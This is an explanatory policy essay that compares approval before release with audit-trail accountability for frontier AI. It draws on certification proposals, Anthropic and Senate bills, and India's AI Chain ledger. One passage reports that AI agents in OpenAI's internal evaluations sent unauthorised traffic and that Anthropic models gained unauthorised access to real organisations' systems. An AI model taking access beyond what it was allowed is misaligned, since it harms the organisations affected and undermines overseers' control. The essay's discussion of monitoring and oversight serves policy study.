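# Audit trails or approval before release: two ways to oversee frontier AI

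## What approval before release and accountability through records each require

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Customers may use it for tasks as different as drafting contracts and searching computer code for flaws, so its makers cannot list every use in advance. Governments that want to limit harm from these models have two broad options. Under pre-deployment certification, or certification for short, a company may not release a model until an authorised body has examined and approved it. Under trail-based accountability, the company may release the model without approval, but it and its customers must keep records that an authority can later use to detect harm, identify who caused it and impose consequences. These records form an audit trail, a time-ordered account of who did what, with which model and when.

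Both approaches predate AI. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs before anyone may sell the planes, and medicines agencies do the same for drugs. Tax and financial authorities rely mostly on records. A shop needs no permission for each sale but has to keep its invoices, and a bank must send the authorities a suspicious activity report if it suspects a transaction involves crime.

Either approach has to define which models it covers. Laws usually identify frontier models by training compute, the amount of calculation that went into training, and by the developer's revenue. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites training compute as an example of a proxy that can go wrong, and recommends thresholds that can change as the technology changes. It also matters whether a company is the developer, which trains the model, the deployer, which puts it to use in a product or organisation, or both.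 Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, give the example of Microsoft, which built OpenAI's systems into its products but did not develop GPT-4.

### One model from training to investigation

Suppose a developer trains a frontier model and a retail bank later builds a mortgage assistant on it. The bank example comes from *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), which uses it to identify the records an investigator would want.

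Certification can start before training. *Certified Safe* (2024) adapts the US Federal Aviation Administration's procedure for approving aircraft types. If the planned training run exceeds a large compute threshold, the developer needs an authorisation, which sets a timeline, includes an estimate of how the model's capabilities will grow and confirms the agreed safety and security measures. While the model trains, the developer and regulator list requirements for the finished product and plan experiments for each one. Other schemes require approval only at release. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argues that a licence to deploy may not suffice, partly because someone can steal or leak a model before deployment. Under trail-based accountability, the developer needs no permission to train, but records where the training data came from, how it filtered the data, which settings it used and who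 approved the run.

The company may then use the model internally before any outsider sees it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Staff often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may give the model powers that no customer gets, such as changing experimental code or launching new training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), this stage sometimes lasts a long time, and companies may have reasons to keep their most advanced models internal permanently. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 covered an unreleased model, Model 2. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that it scored 62.8% on a test of how far a model can substitute for the company's researchers, against 54.8% for the earlier Mythos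 Preview. A rule that applies only on release does not cover such a model. An audit trail can, because logging can start before release, but the developer then holds all the records and no customer has a copy to compare.

The next stage is testing. Under certification, the developer runs the planned experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list of requirements. If the results meet the requirements, the regulator issues a deployment card, which sets the legal conditions of use and the developer's continuing duties. Under trail-based accountability, the developer may run the same tests, but no outsider makes a decision based on them. The results go into the record with their scope, the known limitations and the name of whoever signed off.

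Governments have also intervened in model releases without a formal approval law. In June 2026 the US administration revoked public access to Anthropic's model Fable over security fears, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 appeared to be going only to a small set of US companies at the government's request. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, recounts both cases in *What Should Be Done* (2026) and regards them as preapproval in all but name.

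The bank now trains the released model further on old customer-service transcripts, writes standing instructions, connects the model to the catalogue of current rates and switches the assistant on for some of its web and mobile customers. The developer tested the base model before any of these changes. Chan and colleagues concentrate on models in use because testing before deployment does not account for what deployers and users later attach to a model. The developer keeps making changes too, so a certification regime needs a rule about which changes reopen the approval. Kwon and Casper found a similar gap in state laws of 2025, which do not specify what changes to a system oblige a company to update its disclosures. An audit trail records each change as another entry, with a time and a name.

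Months later, a customer follows the assistant's advice and then learns from the bank's underwriters that the recommended mortgage does not suit their income. A loan officer passes the complaint to the bank's risk staff, who need to know which version of the assistant was running that day, what instructions it had, who approved it and whether anyone had made an emergency fix. Ojewale and colleagues observe that in many organisations this information is scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. A working audit trail puts it in one sequence. The trail shows the order of events but does not explain why the assistant gave bad advice, so the bank still has to interview people.

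The developer must also send the authority an incident report for any harm or near miss of a kind specified by law. A certifying regulator also has work to do at this stage. The US aviation and drug agencies both put significant effort into monitoring products after approving them.

### When the authority decides, and on what evidence

The plainest difference is that a certifying authority decides before the public can use the model, while under trail-based accountability it decides after something has gone wrong, and only if it finds out. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar choice as one between ex ante rules and post hoc adjudication.

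*Certified Safe* recounts how a drug that had not been tested for toxicity killed over 100 people in 1937. The American firm S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide after testing only its flavour, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve the shipments, and they recovered the 234 gallons that remained. In 1938 Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale.

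The two approaches also differ in who bears the burden of proof. An applicant for certification has to show that its model is safe enough. It can do this with a safety case, which *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes as a structured case that a training run is acceptably safe, similar to what the builders and operators of nuclear plants already have to produce. Under trail-based accountability, the authority has to show that a particular party broke a rule or caused a harm. This difference matters most when the evidence is poor. A certifier who cannot tell whether a model is safe can refuse it, but an investigator who cannot tell who caused a harm has no case. Legislators can ease the authority's burden somewhat by making a missing record an offence in itself.

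The two approaches also rely on different evidence. A certifier has experiments on a model that the public has not yet used, and has to predict from them how the model will behave after release. An investigator has less to predict, because the records show what happened with real customers and real tools. But those records are created only as people use the model, and by then some people may have been hurt.

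### Disclosure, liability and live monitoring

Other instruments turn up in the same debates, and people often take them for certification or for a trail.

Disclosure means that a developer publishes, or files with a regulator, an account of its safety plans and practices. OpenAI (2026), for instance, explains in its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 how its practices fit Californian and European rules. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe the Californian law as one under which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check their claims. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, would extend such accounts to models used only inside the company, covering their capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Disclosure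 is not certification, because a developer can disclose a plan without anyone having to approve the model. It is not an audit trail either, because a company writes a plan or a summary at one moment, while a trail gains an entry with each event.

Liability means that whoever causes harm pays for it, usually after the injured party sues. A good audit trail makes such a claim easier to prove, but a court can award damages on other evidence, and a regulator can use a company's records to fine it when nobody has sued. Liability is also limited by what a company can pay. A company is judgment-proof when the damages exceed that amount, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether frontier developers would be.

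Live monitoring means watching a model's activity as it happens, usually with software, and stopping an action under way. Chan and colleagues distinguish it from logging with the example of a messaging app, where a moderation filter can delete a harmful message at once without storing anything, while a chat log only keeps messages for later. They note that some cloud providers already offered certain customers language models with live screening for abuse but no logs. A monitor catches only what it can recognise on the spot, such as a breach of a clear rule. Finding a problem that builds up over months or across many users requires stored records.

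### What has to be in place

Approval before release works only if the tests are valid, the examiner is competent and the regulator can refuse. An audit trail works only if the records are complete, someone reads them, they lead to an identifiable party, and that party faces a penalty it wants to avoid. Supporters of the two approaches disagree mostly about whether these conditions can hold for frontier AI. The main questions are whether tests before release predict what a model does afterwards, whether anyone can trust the records, whether anyone reads them, and whether penalties after the fact can deter a catastrophe.

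A test is valid if systems that pass it tend to behave safely in use. Aircraft makers test a prototype by putting it under load, exposing it to extreme conditions and flying it. Equivalent tests for AI are harder to specify. *Certified Safe* argues for certification, but the five major challenges it identifies include writing a comprehensive list of requirements and devising reliable experiments to demonstrate that a system meets each one.

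Approval before release requires an examiner with expertise, time, access to the model and the power to refuse. An FDA review team has 6 to 10 months for a drug application and broad freedom to investigate what the firm has reported. An examiner who cannot refuse can only advise. According to *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), outside evaluators at most AI laboratories are now in roughly that position, able to ask, warn or publish but not to stop anything. A short deadline also weakens the power to refuse. The 1938 law gave the FDA just 60 days to turn down an unsafe drug, and Congress did not extend this to 180 days until 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad.

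The hardest condition for an audit trail to meet is probably completeness, which means that the record contains every event it should. People easily confuse this with tamper-evidence, which means that anyone who checks the record can detect a later change or deletion, for instance because each entry carries a mathematical fingerprint of the one before. Tamper-evidence does not prevent changes, or show that the original entry was true or that the company made an entry at all. The integrity checks that Ojewale and colleagues propose confirm only that a timeline is complete "relative to the stored log".

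Evidence that records are complete has to come from another source. Tax offices get it from third-party reporting, in which a bank, customer or supplier sends them its own information about the taxpayer. They also use cross-matching, which compares two parties' separate records of the same transaction. If a buyer reports a purchase but the seller reports no sale, one of them has to explain the discrepancy.

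Accountability through records also requires someone to read them. AI agents are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and developers can design them to log their activities in detail. But *Governing AI Agents* (2025) says that agents work at a speed and scale that "defy traditional monitoring mechanisms", and Ojewale and colleagues expect a large system to produce millions of entries. Rosenbacke and colleagues report a recent case. In May 2026 engineers at OpenAI noticed some unauthorised traffic from agents in the company's internal training and evaluations, but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. After OpenAI disclosed this, Anthropic scanned roughly 141,000 transcripts it already held from its own evaluations and found three incidents, later four, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

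A log entry must then be traceable to a person or company. That can be difficult because the developer, the bank and the supplier of a connected tool may all contribute to one piece of bad advice, and an agent can start other agents. Chan and colleagues propose labelling an agent's actions with agent identifiers, which can link those actions to the agent's user, developer and deployer.

Accountability through records also requires that whoever is held responsible has something to lose. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, where a person must explain a decision, from accountability, where the explanation can lead to correction, remedy or punishment. A record on its own provides only answerability. If a bank recommends the wrong mortgage, compensation and a fine may well be enough. It is much less clear what sanction would matter to a foreign state that has stolen a model, or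 to a developer whose model has done more damage than the company is worth.

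## The case for requiring approval before release

Supporters of approval before release argue mainly that some harms cannot be reversed. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon, withdrawing the model afterwards does not remove the weapon. The theft of a model cannot be undone either. A trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, amount to a single computer file, and *Certified Safe* points out that whoever copies it gets the trained model without spending hundreds of millions of dollars. On this view, a fine comes too late and may not deter anyone.

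Supporters also distrust developers' incentives. A developer and its customers get most of the benefit of a successful model, while the risk of a disaster falls on everybody, and a company that cuts its tests short reaches the market before its rivals. The developer also knows far more about its model than any official does, and it has little reason to share bad news unless it needs permission to release the model.

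The current proposals grew out of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues. It gave three reasons why frontier models are hard to regulate: dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, developers struggle to keep a deployed model from causing harm, and capabilities spread quickly. It called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to enforce the standards, possibly including licences. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, the head of the research organisation RAND, told the US Senate that they supported licensing. *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, by Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, proposed licences for developers that tested models before deployment, managed risks and reported incidents. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme technological risks, went further in 2024, proposing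 that independent assessors have the authority to prohibit a release and that the developer bear the burden of proof.

### One certification scheme from start to finish

*Certified Safe* turned the general idea into a procedure. It describes a hypothetical Federal AI Administration inside the US Department of Energy and divides a model's life into five phases. Each phase ends with a gate that the developer cannot pass until the agency approves a document or an action.

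While a developer is still collecting ideas for its next model, it reports how many floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) it plans to use for training. If the number exceeds 10²⁶, the developer has to go through the full procedure. No model had used that many when the schematic appeared in 2024. Computation is a crude measure of danger, but a developer can calculate it in advance, and a training run of that size costs so much that it is hard to hide. The agency may also apply the procedure to a project slightly below the threshold or one with an unusual design.

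A board then decides at every later gate. It consists of independent machine-learning experts, senior agency officials and any consultants it asks for. Before training, the developer sends the board a full description of the model and its planned uses, a schedule for the training run, and an account of its safety measures and the security of its data centres. It also has to forecast the model's test scores at set points during training. The board examines these forecasts most closely because they determine how much protection the model needs. It may stop the run if the forecasts prove too low, for instance if a model already matches the best existing systems a third of the way through training and seems likely to improve a great deal more. A developer also has reason not to forecast too high, since it would then pay for security it didn't need.

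The agency and the developer prepare for the examination during the several months of training. The agency leads the work on the list of requirements, called the certification basis, and the developer leads the work on the tests. Each requirement should be as specific as possible, such as a maximum rate of harmful answers on a standard bias test. The requirements depend on the planned use, so a model for trusted staff may face fewer bias requirements than a public chatbot. The agency can add special conditions if something new turns up during training. For example, a model that learns to browse the internet by itself might have to obey websites' robots.txt files, which set out where automated visitors may go.

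After training, the developer runs the tests and must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour with any method that future users would have. Officials watch some of the tests and repeat a sample. *Certified Safe* suggests that they keep their choice of sample secret, which makes it riskier for the developer to report invented results. Officials also have full access to the model's internals and can run their own private tests. For requirements too abstract for any single test, the developer submits a structured argument that ties several results together.

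If the board cannot confirm that the model meets a requirement, it may ask for more evidence or conclude that the model fails as it stands. The developer can then alter the model, which means repeating much of the testing, or apply to release it for a narrower use. A model that passes gets its deployment card, and any deployment outside the card's terms is illegal. The card can also require emergency shutdown procedures, outside monitoring or human oversight.

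The certificate does not need regular renewal, but the developer and the agency have to retest the model periodically, because people keep finding ways to make old models more capable. The developer also reports incidents, admits inspectors and tells the agency before retraining the model to fix a fault. The agency can suspend or revoke the certificate or impose a fine. So even a full certification scheme needs good records of what happens after release.

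*Certified Safe* does not supply the list of requirements. It calls for high confidence that a model is ready but sets no numerical threshold, and it suggests that early lists may have to state broad principles because regulators will lack experience. Until someone writes the list, a developer cannot know what it has to prove, and the board has wide discretion over who passes.

### Why Amodei stopped relying on transparency

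Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supported a much lighter approach until 2026. He explains in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay of June 2026, that he already thought in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help to produce biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But it was unclear what form the danger would take or how best to test for it, and a law written then could have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. He therefore favoured transparency laws, under which developers would disclose their safety procedures and test results and report serious incidents. Legislators could later use this evidence to write precise rules. Anthropic backed such laws in California, New York and Illinois.

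Amodei changed his mind largely because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model built by Anthropic. According to *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company's summary of its proposals, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. Amodei took this as proof that AI models now matter to national security, and he believes that biological risks may soon follow. He also worried that AI was advancing too fast for Congress, which can take several years to act. Four years earlier, models could hardly program at all, and by 2026 they wrote most of the software at the leading AI companies. He now wanted frontier models to undergo tests and audits as aircraft do, and the government to be able to block or reverse a release.

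This position is partly consistent with Amodei's earlier support for disclosure, which he saw partly as a way to gather evidence for binding rules. Mythos provided some of that evidence, but it is stronger evidence that a danger exists than that an examiner could recognise the next one in time. In the framework published with the essay, Anthropic (2026) concedes that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline and that a mature body of independent evaluators does not yet exist.

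### What the 2026 proposals would let a government stop

Anthropic's framework is also looser than the comparison with aircraft suggests. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations (a tenth of the *Certified Safe* threshold) and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They would have to test for four risks: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. They would have to hire an independent evaluator, who would see the company's full risk report and publish an opinion on it.

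A government agency could act if the required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unsuitable or had too little time or access, or if either the developer or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophic harm despite the safeguards. It could then fine the developer, prohibit further releases or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. But the developer may release a model without prior approval unless the agency objects. The evaluator reviews a report that is required only every six months, so a new model could reach the public before any outsider has given an opinion on it.

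*Certified Safe* regards any regulator that can order a recall as effectively an approval regulator. That seems too generous, because a regulator that can only order recalls has to discover the danger first, whereas under certification the developer has to show that the model is safe. Anthropic's framework is still stronger than the one OpenAI published eight days earlier, in which the evaluator cannot block a deployment, as the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out.

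By September a group of senators was negotiating a bill that would also let the government block certain models it judged unsafe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters account of the terms. Companies could challenge the government's decisions in federal court. Developers would owe a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The negotiators had not published a text or settled who would run the tests. Amy Klobuchar, the senior Democrat in the talks, wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

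In October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) summarises its terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to go to court first.

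| Proposal | Models covered | Who tests | Standard of proof | Power to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe*, 2024 | Over 10²⁶ training operations | Developer; the agency watches and repeats a sample | Developer shows that the model meets every requirement | No training or release without approval |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Over 10²⁵ operations, from developers with large AI revenue or spending | Developer; an independent evaluator reviews | Significant risk of catastrophe despite safeguards, or a missing or inadequate evaluation | Agency may prohibit further releases, perhaps only through a court |
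| Senate draft, September 2026 | The most advanced models | In dispute | Government judges the model unsafe | Government blocks; the company may go to court |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Frontier models | Registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | Imminent risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Commerce Department must persuade a federal court |

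Other proposals would impose controls earlier than release. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators based inside the companies, and would let the government block risky training. It would also make developers wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, published on 4 December 2026, would require independent testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, and would ban the most dangerous systems. Because it covers use as well as deployment, it could apply to models that companies run only internally. The strictest plan, a bill summarised in the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary*, would pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency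 had rules and a review process in place.

### The leaked draft and the word "imminent"

An Anthropic spokesperson said that the October draft represented the proposals in the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The draft's compulsory court case does appear in the framework, as one possible safeguard against an overbearing agency. But the framework treated an imminent risk as a reason to let the government act before a court had ruled, whereas the draft lets the government block a model only if the risk is imminent.

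The draft also drops much of what the framework had suggested for keeping evaluators honest. In June Anthropic warned that companies might shop around for the most lenient evaluator, and mentioned licences, public ratings and random assignment as remedies. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves under the draft. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it, and Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period would start only when the assessment was complete.

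Requiring an imminent risk defeats much of the purpose of testing before release. If an evaluator finds that a model can guide an amateur through making a pathogen, the evaluator cannot know who will try it or when, and the first attempt may be a year away. Supporters of certification would block the model's release because of this capability. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would probably need evidence that a particular harm is imminent, and there may be none before release.

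The court would decide without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Hashim adds that the court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't also require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make it harder to get a court order against a dangerous model than it is under existing law, partly because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risks.

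The draft has some advantages, since officials would find it hard to abuse such a narrow power and a numerical threshold gives a company some idea of how the law would apply to it. Hashim also prefers its provisions on security, containment failures and automated research to those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that, unlike the draft, sets requirements for evaluators. After the criticism, Anthropic promised to revise the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Hashim's broader complaint is that the draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. If the draft became law, only Congress could tighten it.

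### Capture, small companies and the power of the state

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests. Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term for Amodei's November plan. The charge is usually that a leading company welcomes expensive rules because its smaller rivals cannot afford them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, instead objects to letting the company that is winning the race design the rules, though he agrees that unregulated competition is dangerous.

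Supporters of certification can reply that others besides Anthropic have backed the idea. Academics proposed licensing in 2023, and groups with no model to sell have asked for stricter rules than Anthropic's. The thresholds would also apply to Anthropic. Amodei offers the company's voluntary steps as proof of its sincerity. According to Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next and will delay training its own next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law.

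These replies work fairly well against the claim that approval is a scheme by incumbents to shut out competitors, but less well against Karpf's worry. The leaked draft suggests that when a leading developer writes the details, the more likely result is a rule too weak to restrain that developer. If so, the remedy is for legislators to write the standard of proof themselves and for someone other than the developer to choose the evaluator and pay for the work. Anthropic's June framework suggested random assignment and pooled funding for this purpose.

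Small companies may still suffer. *Certified Safe* admits that its process could be prohibitively burdensome for new entrants and mentions subsidies as a remedy. A revenue threshold like Anthropic's formally exempts most small companies, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute whether such exemptions protect them. For instance, a start-up that builds its product on a larger company's model would lose that product if the government blocked the model.

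Generous exemptions create a different problem, because small models come to match older, larger ones. *Certified Safe* gives the example of Gopher, the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). By late 2023, a model with 7 billion performed better on a standard test. A company could therefore stay below a fixed threshold and still produce a model as capable as one that would have needed approval a few years earlier. Anthropic suggests eventually adding a threshold based on capabilities. That would cover such models, but someone would have to test small companies' models to find out whether the rules apply to them.

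The last objection is that an authority that can refuse a model can also punish a company it dislikes or demand favours in exchange for approval. Officials have some of this power even without an approval law. In June 2026, they used export controls to force the withdrawal of Fable. The Institute for Law & AI calls this a de facto licensing regime and concludes that Congress should pass a proper law. Supporters' best reply is probably that if officials can already stop a model without published criteria, a statute that lists the permitted grounds and gives the company a right of appeal limits them more than no statute does.

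Anthropic's framework includes several limits of this kind. The agency could act only on the listed violations, never on its own assessment of risk. It would have to treat equally capable models alike, and developers could appeal through a fast court procedure. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, also proposes compensating innocent parties after an emergency intervention. Each protection has a drawback. An agency that may not use its own judgement cannot act when the company and its evaluator have both missed a danger. Requiring a lawsuit protects a disfavoured company well, but a dangerous model could stay in use until the court rules unless the law lets the agency suspend it in the meantime.

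## The case for relying on traceable records instead

An authority that approves models has to know which dangers to look for. Many opponents of approval think nobody knows this well enough yet, and that governments will learn more by watching how people use AI and holding them responsible for the results. Some of them want a permanent record of every use of a model, while others would rely on existing law and better defences against misuse.

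The fullest argument for records comes from India. The government and the engineers who advise it call their approach techno-legal regulation, which means building legal obligations into software so that computers can enforce them or check whether people have complied.

### What the Indian government has proposed

India's IT ministry set up a subcommittee on AI governance in November 2023 and published its report for consultation on 6 January 2025, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group, explains that the subcommittee wanted to move away from "command-and-control" regulation, in which officials prescribe what companies must do, and to supplement the law with technology. The subcommittee suggested giving AI industry participants unique, permanent identities and recording their activities under them. These records would form a liability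 chain that officials could follow to whoever was to blame when harm occurred. The technology lawyer Rahul Matthan described and attacked the plan in Mint's *The Report on AI Regulation*, also in January 2025.

The ministry's official policy is more cautious about new obligations. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (November 2025) conclude that India does not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks". They would have the regulators of finance, telecoms and other sectors govern the uses of AI, not the underlying technology. A company's liability would depend on what it did, how risky that was and whether it took proper care. Most new safeguards would be voluntary, though regulators could later make some compulsory. India's banking regulator, for example, would supervise a bank's mortgage assistant, but nobody would have to approve the model it runs on.

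In January 2026 the government's Principal Scientific Adviser published a white paper that returned to the techno-legal idea. AMLEGALS's *Top 14 Insights from Techno Legal Whitepaper on Strengthening AI Governance* lists its four pillars as standard automated checks, accountability through audit trails, low-cost compliance using public infrastructure, and readiness for future technology. The white paper is less confident than the *Guidelines* that existing law is adequate. DT Next's *Flagging governance risks* reports its warning that current legal instruments are struggling with the speed, scale and complexity of AI.

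The white paper does not argue for records alone, however. The Independent Directors Databank (2026) describes it as an attempt to build legal obligations into a system's design instead of relying only on regulation after the fact. The paper also calls for an AI Safety Institute to test systems and a national database to collect reports of failures (*India's "Techno-Legal" AI Framework Aims to Balance Innovation and Safety*, 2026). It therefore shares some of the certifiers' faith in testing. The main difference is that it expects software and industry self-regulation to do much of what a certifier would do by refusing permission.

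India has not yet settled on a law. On 8 October 2026 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, according to The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026). The ministry had still not released the paper on 6 December, when Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the ministry attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models. The ministry may therefore be reconsidering the risk assessment on which it based the *Guidelines*.

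### What the AI Chain would record

The most detailed design for such a record is the AI Chain, a proposal by iSPIRT, a volunteer-run think tank. It is part of the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture (DEPA), which iSPIRT conceived in 2016, originally to help people share their own data. For example, a loan applicant can let a bank send recent transactions to a lender. An intermediary called a consent manager handles the permission, and a digital document called a consent artefact states which data the lender may have, for what purpose and for how long.

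iSPIRT later extended DEPA to the training of AI models. iSPIRT's *DEPA is India’s structural response to AI’s prevailing political economy* and its companion posts give the example of three pharmaceutical companies that are developing treatments for the same rare disease. Each has trial data on a few hundred patients, too few to train a good model, and none wants to show its data to the others. They sign an electronic contract that sets out permitted uses, then upload their encrypted data to a "confidential clean room", a sealed computing environment that not even its operator can look into. The model trains there, and only the finished model and the logs come out. Auditors can later use the AI Chain to trace where everything came from. In October 2026 the IT ministry published a handbook for this kind of training, which Business Standard's *MeitY launches DEPA handbook to enable secure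 data sharing for AI training* (2026) describes as a way for institutions to collaborate while keeping control of their data.

The AI Chain would extend the record from training to everyday use. Each time someone used a model, the system would issue a receipt with an identifier for the user, the versions of the model and dataset, the type of operation, the time and the responsible operator. The receipt would not include the user's request or the model's answer. Receipts would go into a ledger shared among several parties, with cryptographic checks to expose later changes. Under iSPIRT's *DEPA AI Chain*, a self-regulatory organisation would oversee the system through these logs and "lightweight audits".

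In the mortgage case, investigators could learn from the chain which version of the assistant the customer used and whose data had gone into it. They could then check the contracts to see what each supplier had promised. This would be much faster than searching several companies' emails. But they would still have to get the conversation itself from the bank or the customer.

iSPIRT has tested only some of these ideas in practice. A bank and a financial technology company already use a DEPA clean room to check whether the technology company's customers have accounts at the bank, without the bank seeing the customers' details. The system handled more than 2 million checks in its first two weeks. This shows that the clean room can process a simple question at high volume between two known companies. It is not a test of whether a ledger can establish who caused a harm, and in September 2025 iSPIRT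 was still calling the AI Chain a proposed architecture.

iSPIRT also lists several things that the chain is not meant to do. It can show who made or altered a piece of content, but not whether the content is true. It does not judge whether a system is safe or fair, which iSPIRT leaves to governance, later audits and outside assessments. It cannot bind anyone who stays outside it. And it gives courts evidence but does not replace them. For frontier models, the most serious of these limits are that the chain does not judge safety and that outsiders can ignore it. If a model can help to make a biological weapon, the chain would record its release as accurately as that of a harmless one.

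### The argument from failures nobody can list

iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation* (September 2025) makes the central argument for this approach. To regulate an activity in the ordinary way, legislators first list, as completely as they can, how it might go wrong. They then write rules to prevent each failure, detect it, limit the damage and correct it afterwards. iSPIRT thinks such regulation can be about 80 per cent law and 20 per cent technology. But nobody can write such a list for AI, so iSPIRT would reverse the proportions. Regulators would start with a basic technical system, watch for failures and revise the system as they found new ones.

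iSPIRT's *FAQs and Facts on Techno-Legal Regulation 2.0* (2025) adds that regulators should specify the result they want and let developers choose the method. A regulator might require a developer to protect privacy during training, for instance, without saying how. The post also describes a commercial platform, Musical AI, that allows music models to train only on licensed songs and links each output to the original artist or song. A regulator that wanted to protect copyright would not need to define every kind of music model or make this particular platform compulsory.

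The premise applies to frontier models at least as well as to the uses iSPIRT had in mind, because a frontier model has more uses than a credit-scoring model and therefore more ways to fail. Supporters of certification accept much of this, since *Certified Safe* counts writing a complete list of requirements among its major unsolved problems.

Regulators can wait and learn from failures only when the failures are small enough to survive and common enough to learn from. If a lender's model wrongly refuses loans, the regulator can compensate the applicants and change the rule. But an engineered pandemic might kill millions of people before anyone changed the rules. A certifier can also be useful without a complete list of dangers, because it can refuse a model over a single known one. Records also depend partly on foresight, because someone has to decide in advance what goes into each receipt,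 and a failure that nobody foresaw may leave no useful trace.

Specifying results instead of methods is easier for data sharing than for catastrophic risk. iSPIRT says that a techno-legal rule needs well-defined measurements, or at least reasonable proxies, and regular audits. Engineers have such a measurement for privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise during training and puts a numerical limit on how much the model can reveal about any one person. Nobody has a comparable number for how much a model would help someone build a weapon. A regulator could require developers to limit that help, but would need tests very like a certifier's to check whether they had.

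### Too few officials and too much change

iSPIRT's next argument concerns the number of people that enforcement requires. "We don't have thousands of judges to adjudicate AI harm," it writes, nor enough auditors to check compliance in a country of 1.4 billion people. Companies could therefore claim to obey the law while breaking it, and the people least able to afford a lawyer would suffer first. Software can check the signatures on far more receipts than any inspectorate could read.

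This argument is good for ordinary uses of AI, because a country may have thousands of lenders, clinics and employers using automated systems, and no authority could examine every system in advance. It is much weaker against certifying frontier models, because only a few companies build them. A certifier would need only a small number of very capable examiners, though they may be hard to hire.

The shortage of officials may not be a reason to use a ledger either. In its response to the subcommittee's report, the Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, urged the government to strengthen existing institutions before turning to technological measures. It also questioned whether India had good enough data for a techno-legal approach on this scale. Its advice is sensible, because automation covers only part of the work. A computer can confirm that a bank signed a receipt,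 but a person still has to decide whether the bank treated its customer badly.

Supporters of records also argue that regulation has to keep up with the technology. The second FAQ borrows a principle from systems theory that a regulator must react and adapt at least as quickly as the system it controls. The principle applies to frontier models, which developers and customers keep changing after release.

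But recording changes quickly in a ledger doesn't make people respond faster, as OpenAI's delay in understanding its agents' unauthorised traffic showed. Systems that change quickly need live monitoring as well as records. A certifier can also reopen its approval when a developer makes a large enough change. The speed of change is therefore a strong reason to keep records after approval, but a much weaker reason to drop approval.

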